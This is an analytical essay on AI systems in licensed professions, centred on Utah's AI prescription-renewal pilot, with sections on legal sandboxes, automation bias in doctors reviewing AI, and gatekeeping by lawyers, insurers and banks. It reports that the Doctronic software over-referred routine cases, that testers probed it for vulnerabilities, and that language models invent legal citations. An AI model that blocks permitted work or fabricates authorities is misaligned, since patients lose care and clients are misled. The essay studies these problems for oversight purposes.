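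The commission could also avoid most of this risk by arguing its case without issuing orders. A board that only objects to a service, as Utah's medical board did to the state's AI prescribing pilot, hasn't excluded anyone. If the board persuades the legislature to ban the service, the ban is also immune from antitrust law.

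## Pilots under legal waivers: what happened when the gate was opened

Utah has gone further than any other state in suspending licence requirements for AI. Since December 2025, the company Doctronic has used an AI agent there to renew prescriptions, which the law normally allows only licensed prescribers to do. The agent's decisions have mostly matched those of the doctors who check them. But it has handled few patients, and doctors who work for Doctronic did most of the checking.

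### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it run a regulatory sandbox for companies in any industry. The office can waive a rule only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the state's Division of Professional Licensing, which the medical board only advises. So practising doctors had no veto, although Friedman and Stigler expected a trade to control entry to its own work.

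The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of the pilot. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

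The agreement lists about 190 drugs, including contraceptives, some vitamins, and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances such as opioids. Injectables and drugs for attention deficit disorder are also excluded, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Patients pay $4 per renewal, which Doctronic says covers identity checks and fetching records (Medical Economics, 2026).

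Doctors review less of the work as the pilot goes on:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

Press accounts give other thresholds. Medical Economics reports that the first phase lasts for 250 decisions in each drug class, which would be over 2,000 reviews across the roughly nine classes on the list. That threshold may explain why Doctronic was still in the first phase after seven months.

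The cost of review varies greatly between phases. Suppose a doctor costs $120 an hour and spends three minutes on each renewal. Reviewing every case then costs $6 a renewal, more than the $4 the patient pays. Reviewing one case in 20 costs an average of 30 cents a renewal. The service can therefore make money only if the state eventually allows most renewals without a doctor's review.

During the pilot, the division won't treat the software's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice or discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. A prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who no longer reads it. Patients keep their right to sue, and either the office or the company may end the agreement at any time.

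### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The software recommended renewing 72 per cent of the requests it assessed and passed the rest to a doctor. The first doctor to review each recommendation agreed in 91 per cent of cases. In the others, the doctor wanted more information, such as a recent blood test, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

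The 97 per cent figure overstates agreement because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had queried, so the second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. A second doctor would probably have queried some of the 66 cases that the first approved. The 91 per cent figure is fairer, though some of the remaining 9 per cent reflects ordinary differences between doctors.

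Both figures are lower than the one cited when the pilot began. Axios had reported, from the company's data, that the software's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99 per cent of cases. Doctronic's proposal to the state gives a similar figure, but it comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the software's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2 per cent of the time. Those patients had new complaints, so the study provides little evidence of how well the software can judge whether someone should stay on a blood thinner for another 90 days.

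Doctors also thought the software had been overly cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it passed to them, or about nine of every 100 requests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's comment that overcaution in a new system is "appropriate and welcome". Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This would give more patients what they asked for, but it would make the first five months' results a poorer guide, because doctors would have reviewed a more cautious system than the one patients later used.

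Doctronic's own doctors did all these reviews. They had a reason to be lenient, because their employer can't move to the next phase until the results look safe. They could also lose their patients' trust, and perhaps their licences, by approving dangerous renewals, so the figures have some value. But a similar conflict of interest was enough to make the Supreme Court distrust North Carolina's dental board.

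### Why the AI completed so few requests

On 22 October 2026 the Utah radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published figures that Doctronic had reported to the state. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises them. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. If it had recommended renewal for 72 per cent of all requests, it would have made nearly 1,700 recommendations.

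Escalation explains only part of the gap. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, told the Associated Press that the software often referred uncontroversial decisions to doctors (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But if it had referred 28 per cent of all 2,317 requests, that would account for only about 650 of them.

Most of the others probably never reached a decision. The software turns people away if it can't match their name to the bottle, and some patients must have asked for a drug that isn't on the list or given up halfway. If the 600 completed requests make up the 72 per cent, the software assessed only about 830 requests, and almost 1,500 ended before that stage. The two sets of figures also cover different periods, and "completed" may exclude cases where a doctor asked for more information. Neither the company nor the state seems to have published an explanation of how the figures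 fit together.

The agreement rate suggests how good the software's judgement is when it has a complete case. The completion rate shows how often a patient who asks for a renewal gets one without a doctor taking over, and by that measure the pilot has saved doctors little time so far.

The October figures also include 13 renewals in which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. If doctors reviewed about 600 renewals, that is roughly 2 per cent, close to the 3 per cent that neither doctor approved in the earlier data. At $6 a review, checking 600 renewals costs $3,600, or about $280 for each of the 13. Review is worth the money if the average error of this kind would cause more than $280 of harm, which seems likely for heart drugs and blood thinners. In the third phase, when doctors review a 5 to 10 per cent sample, they would on average see about one of the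 13, and only after the patient had the pills.

These cases are the best evidence from any of the pilots that sign-off works as an oversight point, but the evidence is weaker because no one independent judged them. The state has begun its own review, but it relies on 10 volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor, and they had not finished as of October.

### The medical board asks for a halt

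The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter dated 20 April and signed by eight doctors and three physician assistants. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision because a patient may have developed side effects or started another drug. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that blood thinners, for example, become dangerous if a patient has since developed a stomach ulcer.

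The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and that it should have discussed the letter at a public meeting. They also offered to share the pilot's data and consult the board on future proposals.

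A halt in April would have protected few patients, because doctors were reading everything, and it would have cut off the data needed to judge the later phases. But the board was right that the state should have asked it first. Officials did consult doctors and pharmacists before launch and removed several drugs on their advice. But flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, stayed on the list until members of the medical and pharmacy boards criticised it in public. The state's AI office then proposed removing it. A board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, was overseeing the programme at the time, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026).

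In its letter, the board accused others of letting financial motives override safety, and a critic could say the same of doctors who defend their monopoly on prescribing. The accusation is weaker here than it was against North Carolina's dentists, because doctors often complain that refills take time away from patients. Doctronic used those complaints to argue for its pilot. But some practices do insist on a paid visit before they renew a prescription, so doctors would lose some income if an AI handled renewals.

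The more important objection came from the American College of Physicians, an association of specialists in internal medicine, which warned that agreement between the software and reviewing doctors doesn't by itself show that the software is safe without them. Boyd later told Fierce Healthcare that his office and the board had set up a joint working group. This gave the board a regular say, but it still had no veto.

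### Whether the software needs the patient's records

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not the doctor's reasons for prescribing them or the patient's latest blood test results. If a patient's kidneys had weakened since the original prescription, for example, the pharmacy records would look the same. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's full health record before renewing any prescription.

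The office weighed three options. The strictest would have let Doctronic renew a prescription only if it retrieved the record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment with one of its clinicians. The second, which the office chose, required Doctronic to recommend one of these steps and note the reason if the patient declined. The third would have changed nothing.

The office mainly argued that human prescribers often work without full records too. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can give a patient an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own files, and doctors often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. A strict rule would therefore hold the AI to a higher standard than some pharmacists and doctors. The office also worried about access, because an estimated 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and so may have no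 useful record to fetch.

The access argument is weaker than it looks, because the strict option included the free appointment, so a patient without a doctor could still have used the service by talking to one of Doctronic's. That option would mainly have burdened Doctronic, which normally charges $39 for a video visit, and patients who didn't want a visit.

The office also argued that the drug list left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But later in the same memo, it proposed that patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. Nonalgorithmic mentions two more listed drugs that need blood tests, levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure. It also quotes Jaiswal and colleagues, who objected in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August that "Rules cannot escalate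 on data the system does not see."

The office acknowledged that the comparison with pharmacists has a limit. An emergency refill covers a short gap, usually a month at most, and the pharmacist may know the customer. Doctronic's patients have long-term conditions, where changes since the last visit matter most. So the office proposed extra checks for the riskier drugs. Someone on a blood thinner would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, start with a 30-day supply, see a doctor after about 90 days and have a doctor's review twice a year after that. These rules bring humans back where a mistake could kill someone and let the software handle antihistamines alone, which makes more sense than having people review a fixed share of all refills.

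The memo also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals. In late August, Jaiswal and colleagues described the terms as still limiting damages and requiring patients to arbitrate individually. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers its AI, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts haven't yet decided who is responsible for an AI's medical errors.

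### Nolla and first prescriptions

Renewing a prescription relies on a diagnosis that a human has already made. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system makes the diagnosis itself and treats acne. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) describes the agreement as the first state-regulated route for an AI system to issue initial prescriptions.

The design follows Doctronic's on a smaller scale. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) in Becker's Hospital Review, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which rules out isotretinoin, an acne pill that causes severe birth defects. If the software mistakes rosacea for acne, the patient will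 probably have a few weeks of irritated skin. That makes acne a sensible place to start, but Utah can't conclude from a good result there that an AI should prescribe a patient's first heart drug.

Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that outside evaluators will take part in Utah's new round of pilots, which also includes physical therapy for women who have recently given birth. Evaluators who don't work for the developer would remove the main weakness in Doctronic's agreement figures. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists Legion and August AI among the companies with pilots and says that two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

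### Legal services in Utah and Arizona

Utah had already tried a sandbox for legal services. In August 2020 its Supreme Court, which regulates legal practice in the state, began to authorise companies owned by non-lawyers, and in some cases let non-lawyers or software give legal advice. Companies had to report regularly on the services they sold and the complaints they received. The court's innovation office looked for three kinds of harm: customers getting a wrong or inappropriate legal result, failing to use a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, or buying a service they didn't need.

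Utah's office has reported roughly one complaint of harm for every several thousand services. *Legal Innovation After Reform* (2022), a study of Utah and Arizona by Engstrom and colleagues at Stanford Law School, found no sign of substantial harm to consumers in either state's complaint data.

Unlike Utah, Arizona relaxed the rule about who may profit from legal work much more than the rule about who may do it. Since 2021 it has permanently allowed non-lawyers to own law firms, but each firm must have a compliance lawyer. People who give legal advice still need a licence, though the state created a new one for paraprofessionals with less training than lawyers. Arizona also collects less data on individual services than Utah, so it is hard to turn its complaints into a rate.

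Even in Utah, most authorised companies served customers through lawyers, and only a handful relied on software without a lawyer's involvement. The low complaint rate is therefore mainly evidence about non-lawyer ownership. It also can't be compared with the rate for ordinary law firms, because nobody counts how many services those firms provide for each complaint.

Many errors also don't show up in complaints or customer reviews. A tenant who settles a $3,000 claim for $500 may be pleased with the result. Utah partly dealt with this by having lawyers audit samples of work from riskier companies.

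Utah's programme has since shrunk and Arizona's has grown. Utah's court tightened its conditions and asked companies to show that they served people who lacked access to legal help. By 2025 only about a dozen companies remained there, while Arizona had licensed more than a hundred. Investors evidently prefer a permanent licence to a temporary waiver, which is a problem for sandboxes in general. A company that might lose its permission in a year has little reason to spend heavily on serving the state well.

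### Garfield, an English law firm built on AI

England could authorise an AI-based law firm without a legal waiver. Its law reserves only certain legal activities, including the conduct of litigation, and lets the regulator authorise firms as well as individuals. In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield, a firm founded by a former commercial litigator and a physicist to help small businesses collect unpaid debts of up to £10,000.

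Garfield's software reads the invoice, drafts a reminder and then a formal demand, and prepares the court claim if the debtor still doesn't pay. Prices started at about £2 for a letter. A solicitor charging £200 an hour would use up a £300 debt in 90 minutes, so many of Garfield's customers would otherwise have written the money off.

The regulator set conditions that address the software's weaknesses. The client must approve each step. The system may not propose case law, because language models tend to invent it. Named solicitors answer for everything the firm does, and the firm must carry insurance. One of the founders planned to check every output at first and later only samples, much as Doctronic does, but at Garfield the human who stops checking every output remains fully liable. The English model is closest to the American treatment of robo-advisers.

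The arrangement protects the client better than the person the claim is made against. If a debtor ignores a claim in an English county court, the creditor can usually get a default judgment without a judge considering whether the debt was real. Someone who never saw the letter may learn of an incorrect claim only when a lender turns them down. Cheap claims make this more likely, however careful the software is, and client approval and the firm's insurance do little about it. Neither the regulator nor the firm appears to have published error rates, so it isn't possible to say how often this happens.

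### Harms too rare for a pilot to find

After about three months of the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. It also said that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The absence of known incidents is reassuring about the software and the doctors together, but it is little evidence about the software alone, because a doctor who refuses a dangerous renewal prevents the injury that would have shown it was dangerous.

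The first two phases are also small, with 1,250 patients in total. Suppose a fault in the software endangers one patient in 1,000, and any doctor who sees such a case will recognise it. There is a 78 per cent chance that no such case turns up among the first 250 patients. There is still a 29 per cent chance that none turns up among all 1,250, in which case the software would enter the third phase with a perfect record.

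Doctors who read only a sample of renewals would be slow to find the fault. If the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month, with one dangerous prescription among them each month, and doctors read 5 per cent, there is a 54 per cent chance that they will miss every dangerous renewal for a year. Reading 10 per cent reduces that to 28 per cent. The harm might be discovered another way, but a patient who bleeds internally may go to a hospital that doesn't know an AI renewed the prescription, and the agreement requires Doctronic to report only the injuries it becomes aware of.

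Patients in a pilot may also be unusual, because they chose to use an AI and most presumably told it the truth. An outside team that tried to trick Doctronic's software found potential vulnerabilities, although the state says that hard limits prevent the software from dispensing controlled drugs. People who want pills they shouldn't have are more likely to look for such weaknesses once the service is well known and no doctor reads the requests.

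The hardest thing to establish is whether the AI is safer than the doctors it replaces. If doctors' renewals cause serious harm once in 10,000 cases and the software's twice, it would take around 100,000 renewals to detect the difference with reasonable confidence, even if someone had measured the doctors' rate exactly. At the rate of requests in the first nine months of 2026, Doctronic would need more than 30 years to process that many in Utah. A state could learn faster by matching the company's records with hospital admissions and pooling results with other states, but it would still have to let many more patients use the software to find out.

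## Trials and track records: whether human gatekeepers catch errors and abuse

Doctors who check an AI system's advice catch some of its mistakes and adopt others. In several trials, the system alone did better than doctors using it. Lawyers, insurers' doctors and banks have often done badly as gatekeepers too. The clearest success is a group of US laws that made prescribers look up a patient's drug history before prescribing opioids.

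### Doctors given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Half got the model's real advice and scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning. The others got advice with planted errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did not lower scores in the other three cases, the drop in the cases with errors averaged about 28 points.

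All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to judge its output critically. ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent used it, so the doctors who read the wrong advice probably did worse than the average suggests.

Experience helps people resist wrong AI suggestions more than a short course does. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. A small breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*,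 also found that doctors with more training were much less prone to automation bias.

Reviewers did far better in a trial of lung pathology software. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists became less accurate by adopting its error in only 12 of those. The software made these errors itself, whereas researchers who plant errors can choose convincing ones. The pathologists could also check the software's answers against the tissue samples.

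The studies with planted errors can't show how much harm automation bias does in practice, because they made the AI wrong in 30 to 50 per cent of cases, and a real system that bad would not last long. But rare errors may be harder to notice. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a particular object in cluttered images. People missed it 7 per cent of the time when half the images contained it, and 30 per cent of the time when only one in 100 did. Rare errors don't always go unnoticed, though, since the lung pathologists avoided most of the software's errors even though it was wrong only about 2 per cent of the time.

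### How the advice looks

The way an AI presents its answer can strongly affect how well reviewers judge it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Neither a bare diagnosis nor a ranked list of five possible diagnoses made a statistically significant difference to accuracy, but a step-by-step explanation raised it by 12.2 percentage points. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the top item on the ranked list 80 per cent of the time and the step-by-step version 30 per cent of the time.

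Explanations don't always help, and citations can make matters worse. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not offset the harm from biased recommendations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with sources and decided whether to change their own. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, doctors who thought that none of the sources supported the AI kept their answer 92 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for doctors who thought that a source did. There were only 48 such decisions, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap is very wide.

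The radiologists could compare each step of an explanation with the patient's scan. The dermatologists were judging sources the AI had picked, and a wrong answer can come with a source that seems to fit it. This difference would explain a finding in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of people checking facts in AI output. People trusted the AI more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence than when they saw the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to software more when its answer is harder to verify.

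### When the software is better than its reviewer

In the dermatology study, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with the AI's help, but the counts that Chanda and colleagues give imply that the AI alone was right 87.5 per cent of the time. Across 736 decisions, the doctors gave the right answer in 31 of the 92 where the AI was wrong, and a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. Overall, they gave 36 fewer correct answers than the AI alone.

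The general condition is simple. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, r the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. Review raises accuracy only if

(1 − a)·r > a·w

In the dermatology study, reviewers corrected about 34 per cent of the AI's wrong answers and spoiled about 10 per cent of its right ones. Review therefore gained about 4 correct answers per 100 cases and lost about 9. If the AI were right 99 per cent of the time, reviewers would have to correct its errors at 99 times the rate at which they spoiled its right answers to break even.

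The doctors were also worse at catching the AI's errors after seeing its answer. Working alone, they were right in 48 of the 92 cases that the AI got wrong, but they kept only 31 of those correct answers after seeing the AI's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study outside medicine, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. It found that AI assistance made them correct the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy went up. A company could therefore report that its reviewers had become more accurate even though their oversight of the AI had become weaker.

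Microsoft's study in *Science*, published on 22 October 2026, shows how far the software may now outperform a reviewer. It used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a second group closer to what emergency departments usually see. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the work, explains how a simulated case runs. The doctor or AI system chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to an answer, while a language model supplies the results from the case file. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, organises this work as a discussion among simulated medical experts.

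According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83 per cent of the difficult cases. Doctors found it in 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without them. The doctors were generalists working alone, and in practice they would send many of these cases to a specialist. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the system still did better on them, scoring 80 per cent to the doctors' 47 per cent.

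Suppose such a doctor, with references, reviews MAI-DxO's answers on the difficult cases, and the two make their mistakes independently. Out of 100 cases, only the software would be right in about 53, and only the doctor in about 6. A doctor who knew which six to overrule could raise accuracy from 83 to 89 per cent, but overruling the software at every disagreement would lower it to 36 per cent. Real doctors and AI systems probably fail on many of the same cases, so six is likely an overestimate.

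Finding those few cases is hard. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), humans were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 per cent of items. But sending decisions to humans when the AI was unsure raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent, because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong.

Trials of doctors using general-purpose chatbots have had similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored 76 per cent with a language model and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than without it, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

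Sign-off can still be useful despite these findings, because accuracy scores give every mistake equal weight. A doctor who wrongly delays a blood thinner renewal may leave the patient having to make a phone call, but wrongly approving one may cause the patient to bleed to death. A reviewer who can only stop a case and ask for more information could therefore prevent serious harm, even if the same person would lower accuracy by rewriting the AI's answers.

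### What a reviewer can still add

Microsoft's simulation gave doctors and software the same case file, which removed one of a doctor's main advantages, observing the patient in person. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), which covers a different study, notes that the AI worked only from text, while clinicians also deal with images, sounds and nonverbal cues. A nurse may notice a patient wince when standing up. A broker visiting a house may smell damp that photographs don't show, and a notary may see a relative answering for the signer.

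Microsoft's next study should be a better test of this. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, Reuters, 2026) reports that the company will test how well the system sorts patients by urgency in the emergency waiting rooms of a Boston hospital. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who evaluate the patients independently.

A second person who reads the same file adds much less. This makes the agreement figures from Utah's Doctronic pilot weaker evidence, because the reviewing doctors apparently judged the software's recommendation without examining the patient afresh, and some of their agreement may be automation bias.

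Reviewers may also lose the skill they need for the job. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent. The study wasn't randomised, so something other than AI may have contributed to the drop. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, argues that whole professions could lose expertise in this way, because each firm saves money by using AI for junior work and relies on others to train the experts who check it. Lovett presents this as a prediction, not as something already observed across a profession. If it is right, a law that requires human sign-off will protect the public less over time unless it also ensures that reviewers keep practising the work themselves.

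### Lawyers who signed invented cases

An invented court decision should be one of the easiest AI errors to catch, because a lawyer can look it up in a legal database in about a minute. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline, and it supplied six decisions that didn't exist. He wasn't admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so an admitted colleague signed the filing, but didn't read the decisions. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them and told the judge, who fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

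The case became famous, but lawyers kept making the same mistake. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions about invented material, though many involved people without lawyers. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of 23 quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated and fined him $10,000. The court refused to make him pay the opposing lawyers' fees, partly because they hadn't noticed the fabrications.

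Judges have missed invented cases too. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial judge's order that relied on two nonexistent decisions. One side's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order for the judge to sign.

These cases show that personal liability doesn't make every lawyer check, even when checking is easy. They don't show how often lawyers miss invented cases, because nobody counts the ones that lawyers found and deleted before filing. They also provide little evidence about subtler mistakes. When an AI agent cites a real decision for a point the decision doesn't quite support, the mistake is much less likely to end up in a database.

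### Insurers' doctors and bulk denials

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, met this requirement for some claims. Software picked out claims where the treatment didn't match a list of approved diagnoses, and a doctor signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, compared with 15,000 hours if they had spent three minutes on each claim.

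Cigna answered that the system speeds up payment for common, cheap procedures. It also said that patients had already received the care, but someone still had to pay for it. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal.

Appeals suggest that insurers' reviews produce many wrong refusals. In 2023, private plans in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, turned down 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment. The health research group KFF found that patients appealed fewer than 12 per cent of the refusals but won 82 per cent of those appeals at least in part. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 82 per cent of all refusals were wrong. When the federal health department's inspectors examined a sample of refused requests from 2019, they found that 13 per cent met Medicare's rules and should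 have been approved.

A doctor at Cigna had the training and authority to approve a claim, but Cigna saved money with every refusal. Texas's ban on denials by AI would not fix this by itself, because an insurer could still let a human make each decision in about a second.

### What banks report and what investigators stop

US banks have to report transactions they suspect involve crime, and they filed much of the 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports the Treasury received in the 2023 financial year. Investigators act directly on few of these reports. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them about their activity in 2017. Their systems raised about 16 million alerts that year, and the banks filed 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 per cent of reports. If that rate applied to all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led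 to a follow-up.

The banks want lighter duties, so they have a reason to stress the waste. Investigators can also search the reports without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated in 2020 that 72 per cent of investigators at six federal agencies had used such reports or related bank filings in the previous few years.

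The reports stop little criminal money, however useful they are to detectives. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1 per cent of criminal money in the global financial system, and probably about 0.2 per cent. Nobody knows the true total, and the estimate doesn't count crime that bank checks deterred. But even if the true share were ten times the 0.2 per cent estimate, about 98 per cent of the money would still get through.

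The law's design partly explains this. A bank generally has 30 days to report a suspicious payment after detecting it, doesn't have to block the payment, and must not tell the customer about the report. Kraakman wanted gatekeepers who reliably stop misconduct, but the law mainly requires banks to report it. An AI agent could move money through several accounts long before anyone read the report.

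Penalties for banks can also backfire. Takáts (2011) argued that if the fine for missing a crime is high and a needless report costs almost nothing, banks will report too much and make the useful reports harder to find. But weak enforcement lets banks neglect monitoring. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after failing to automatically monitor 92 per cent of its transactions by value for more than six years. Criminals had moved hundreds of millions of dollars through its branches, some of it with help from employees bribed with gift cards.

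Banks work harder to stop card fraud than money laundering because they often bear the loss from fraud. Their software scores each card payment as it happens and can refuse it within a second, and fraud costs less than 7 cents in every $100 that people spend on cards worldwide. Banks can detect misuse, but they have less incentive to stop laundering, because refusing a profitable launderer means losing a customer.

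### Looking up a patient's opioids

States began building prescription-monitoring databases decades ago, but most did not at first require doctors to use them. Several later required prescribers to check the database before prescribing opioids, which let economists measure the effect of the requirement separately from that of the database itself. Buchmueller and Carey (2018) compared states using Medicare prescription records from 2007 to 2013. Laws that required a check reduced the share of opioid patients with prescriptions from five or more doctors by 8 per cent, and the share using five or more pharmacies by more than 15 per cent. Databases without that requirement had no measurable effect.

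This is the best evidence of effective gatekeeping in any profession that AI agents may enter. The doctor gets information that the patient may want to hide, and can refuse before the patient gets any pills.

Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2024) studied Kentucky's requirement that doctors check the database, and found that most of the fall in prescribing came from the trouble of having to log in rather than from better information. Doctors also prescribed less to patients with no history of opioid use, about whom the database had no useful information. Some of those patients were probably better off without opioids, but others may have gone without pain relief they needed. If an AI agent did the checking, doctors would no longer have the trouble of logging in, so this part of the benefit would disappear.

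The laws didn't stop people from finding drugs elsewhere. Kim (2021) found that heroin deaths rose after states introduced the requirement. An oversight point can work very well on the route it controls and still fail to reduce total harm if users can easily switch to a route without oversight.

### Boards that discipline their own members

A licence is supposed to give the public a second layer of protection, because a board can take it away. Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, spent four years following licensing boards in Tennessee and interviewed more than 180 people for her book *The Licensing Racket*. She told Freakonomics Radio that boards keep too many good people out of their trades and let too many bad ones stay in.

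The first hearing Allensworth attended concerned a doctor who had given 11 patients drugs in return for sex. The board gave him back his licence and spent most of the hearing on how he could have a chaperone present without patients learning why. Another doctor, Michael LaPaglia, was on probation for drug offences when he began trading in Suboxone, an addiction drug with a high street value. The board let him practise again, and he then sold $50 notes saying that people didn't have Covid, even if they had tested positive. It revoked his licence only after a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and it left him a way to get it back. Allensworth is sure that the board wouldn't have acted without the criminal case and the publicity, some of which came from her own reporting.

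Boards often say they lack information about misconduct. Allensworth could test this excuse after federal agents arrested about 30 Tennessee professionals for dealing opioids. The names were public and the boards could have suspended the licences at once, but they did nothing at meeting after meeting. They told her they wanted to wait for the trials, which could take a year or two. Meanwhile, criminal judges with no medical training had to decide what the accused could prescribe.

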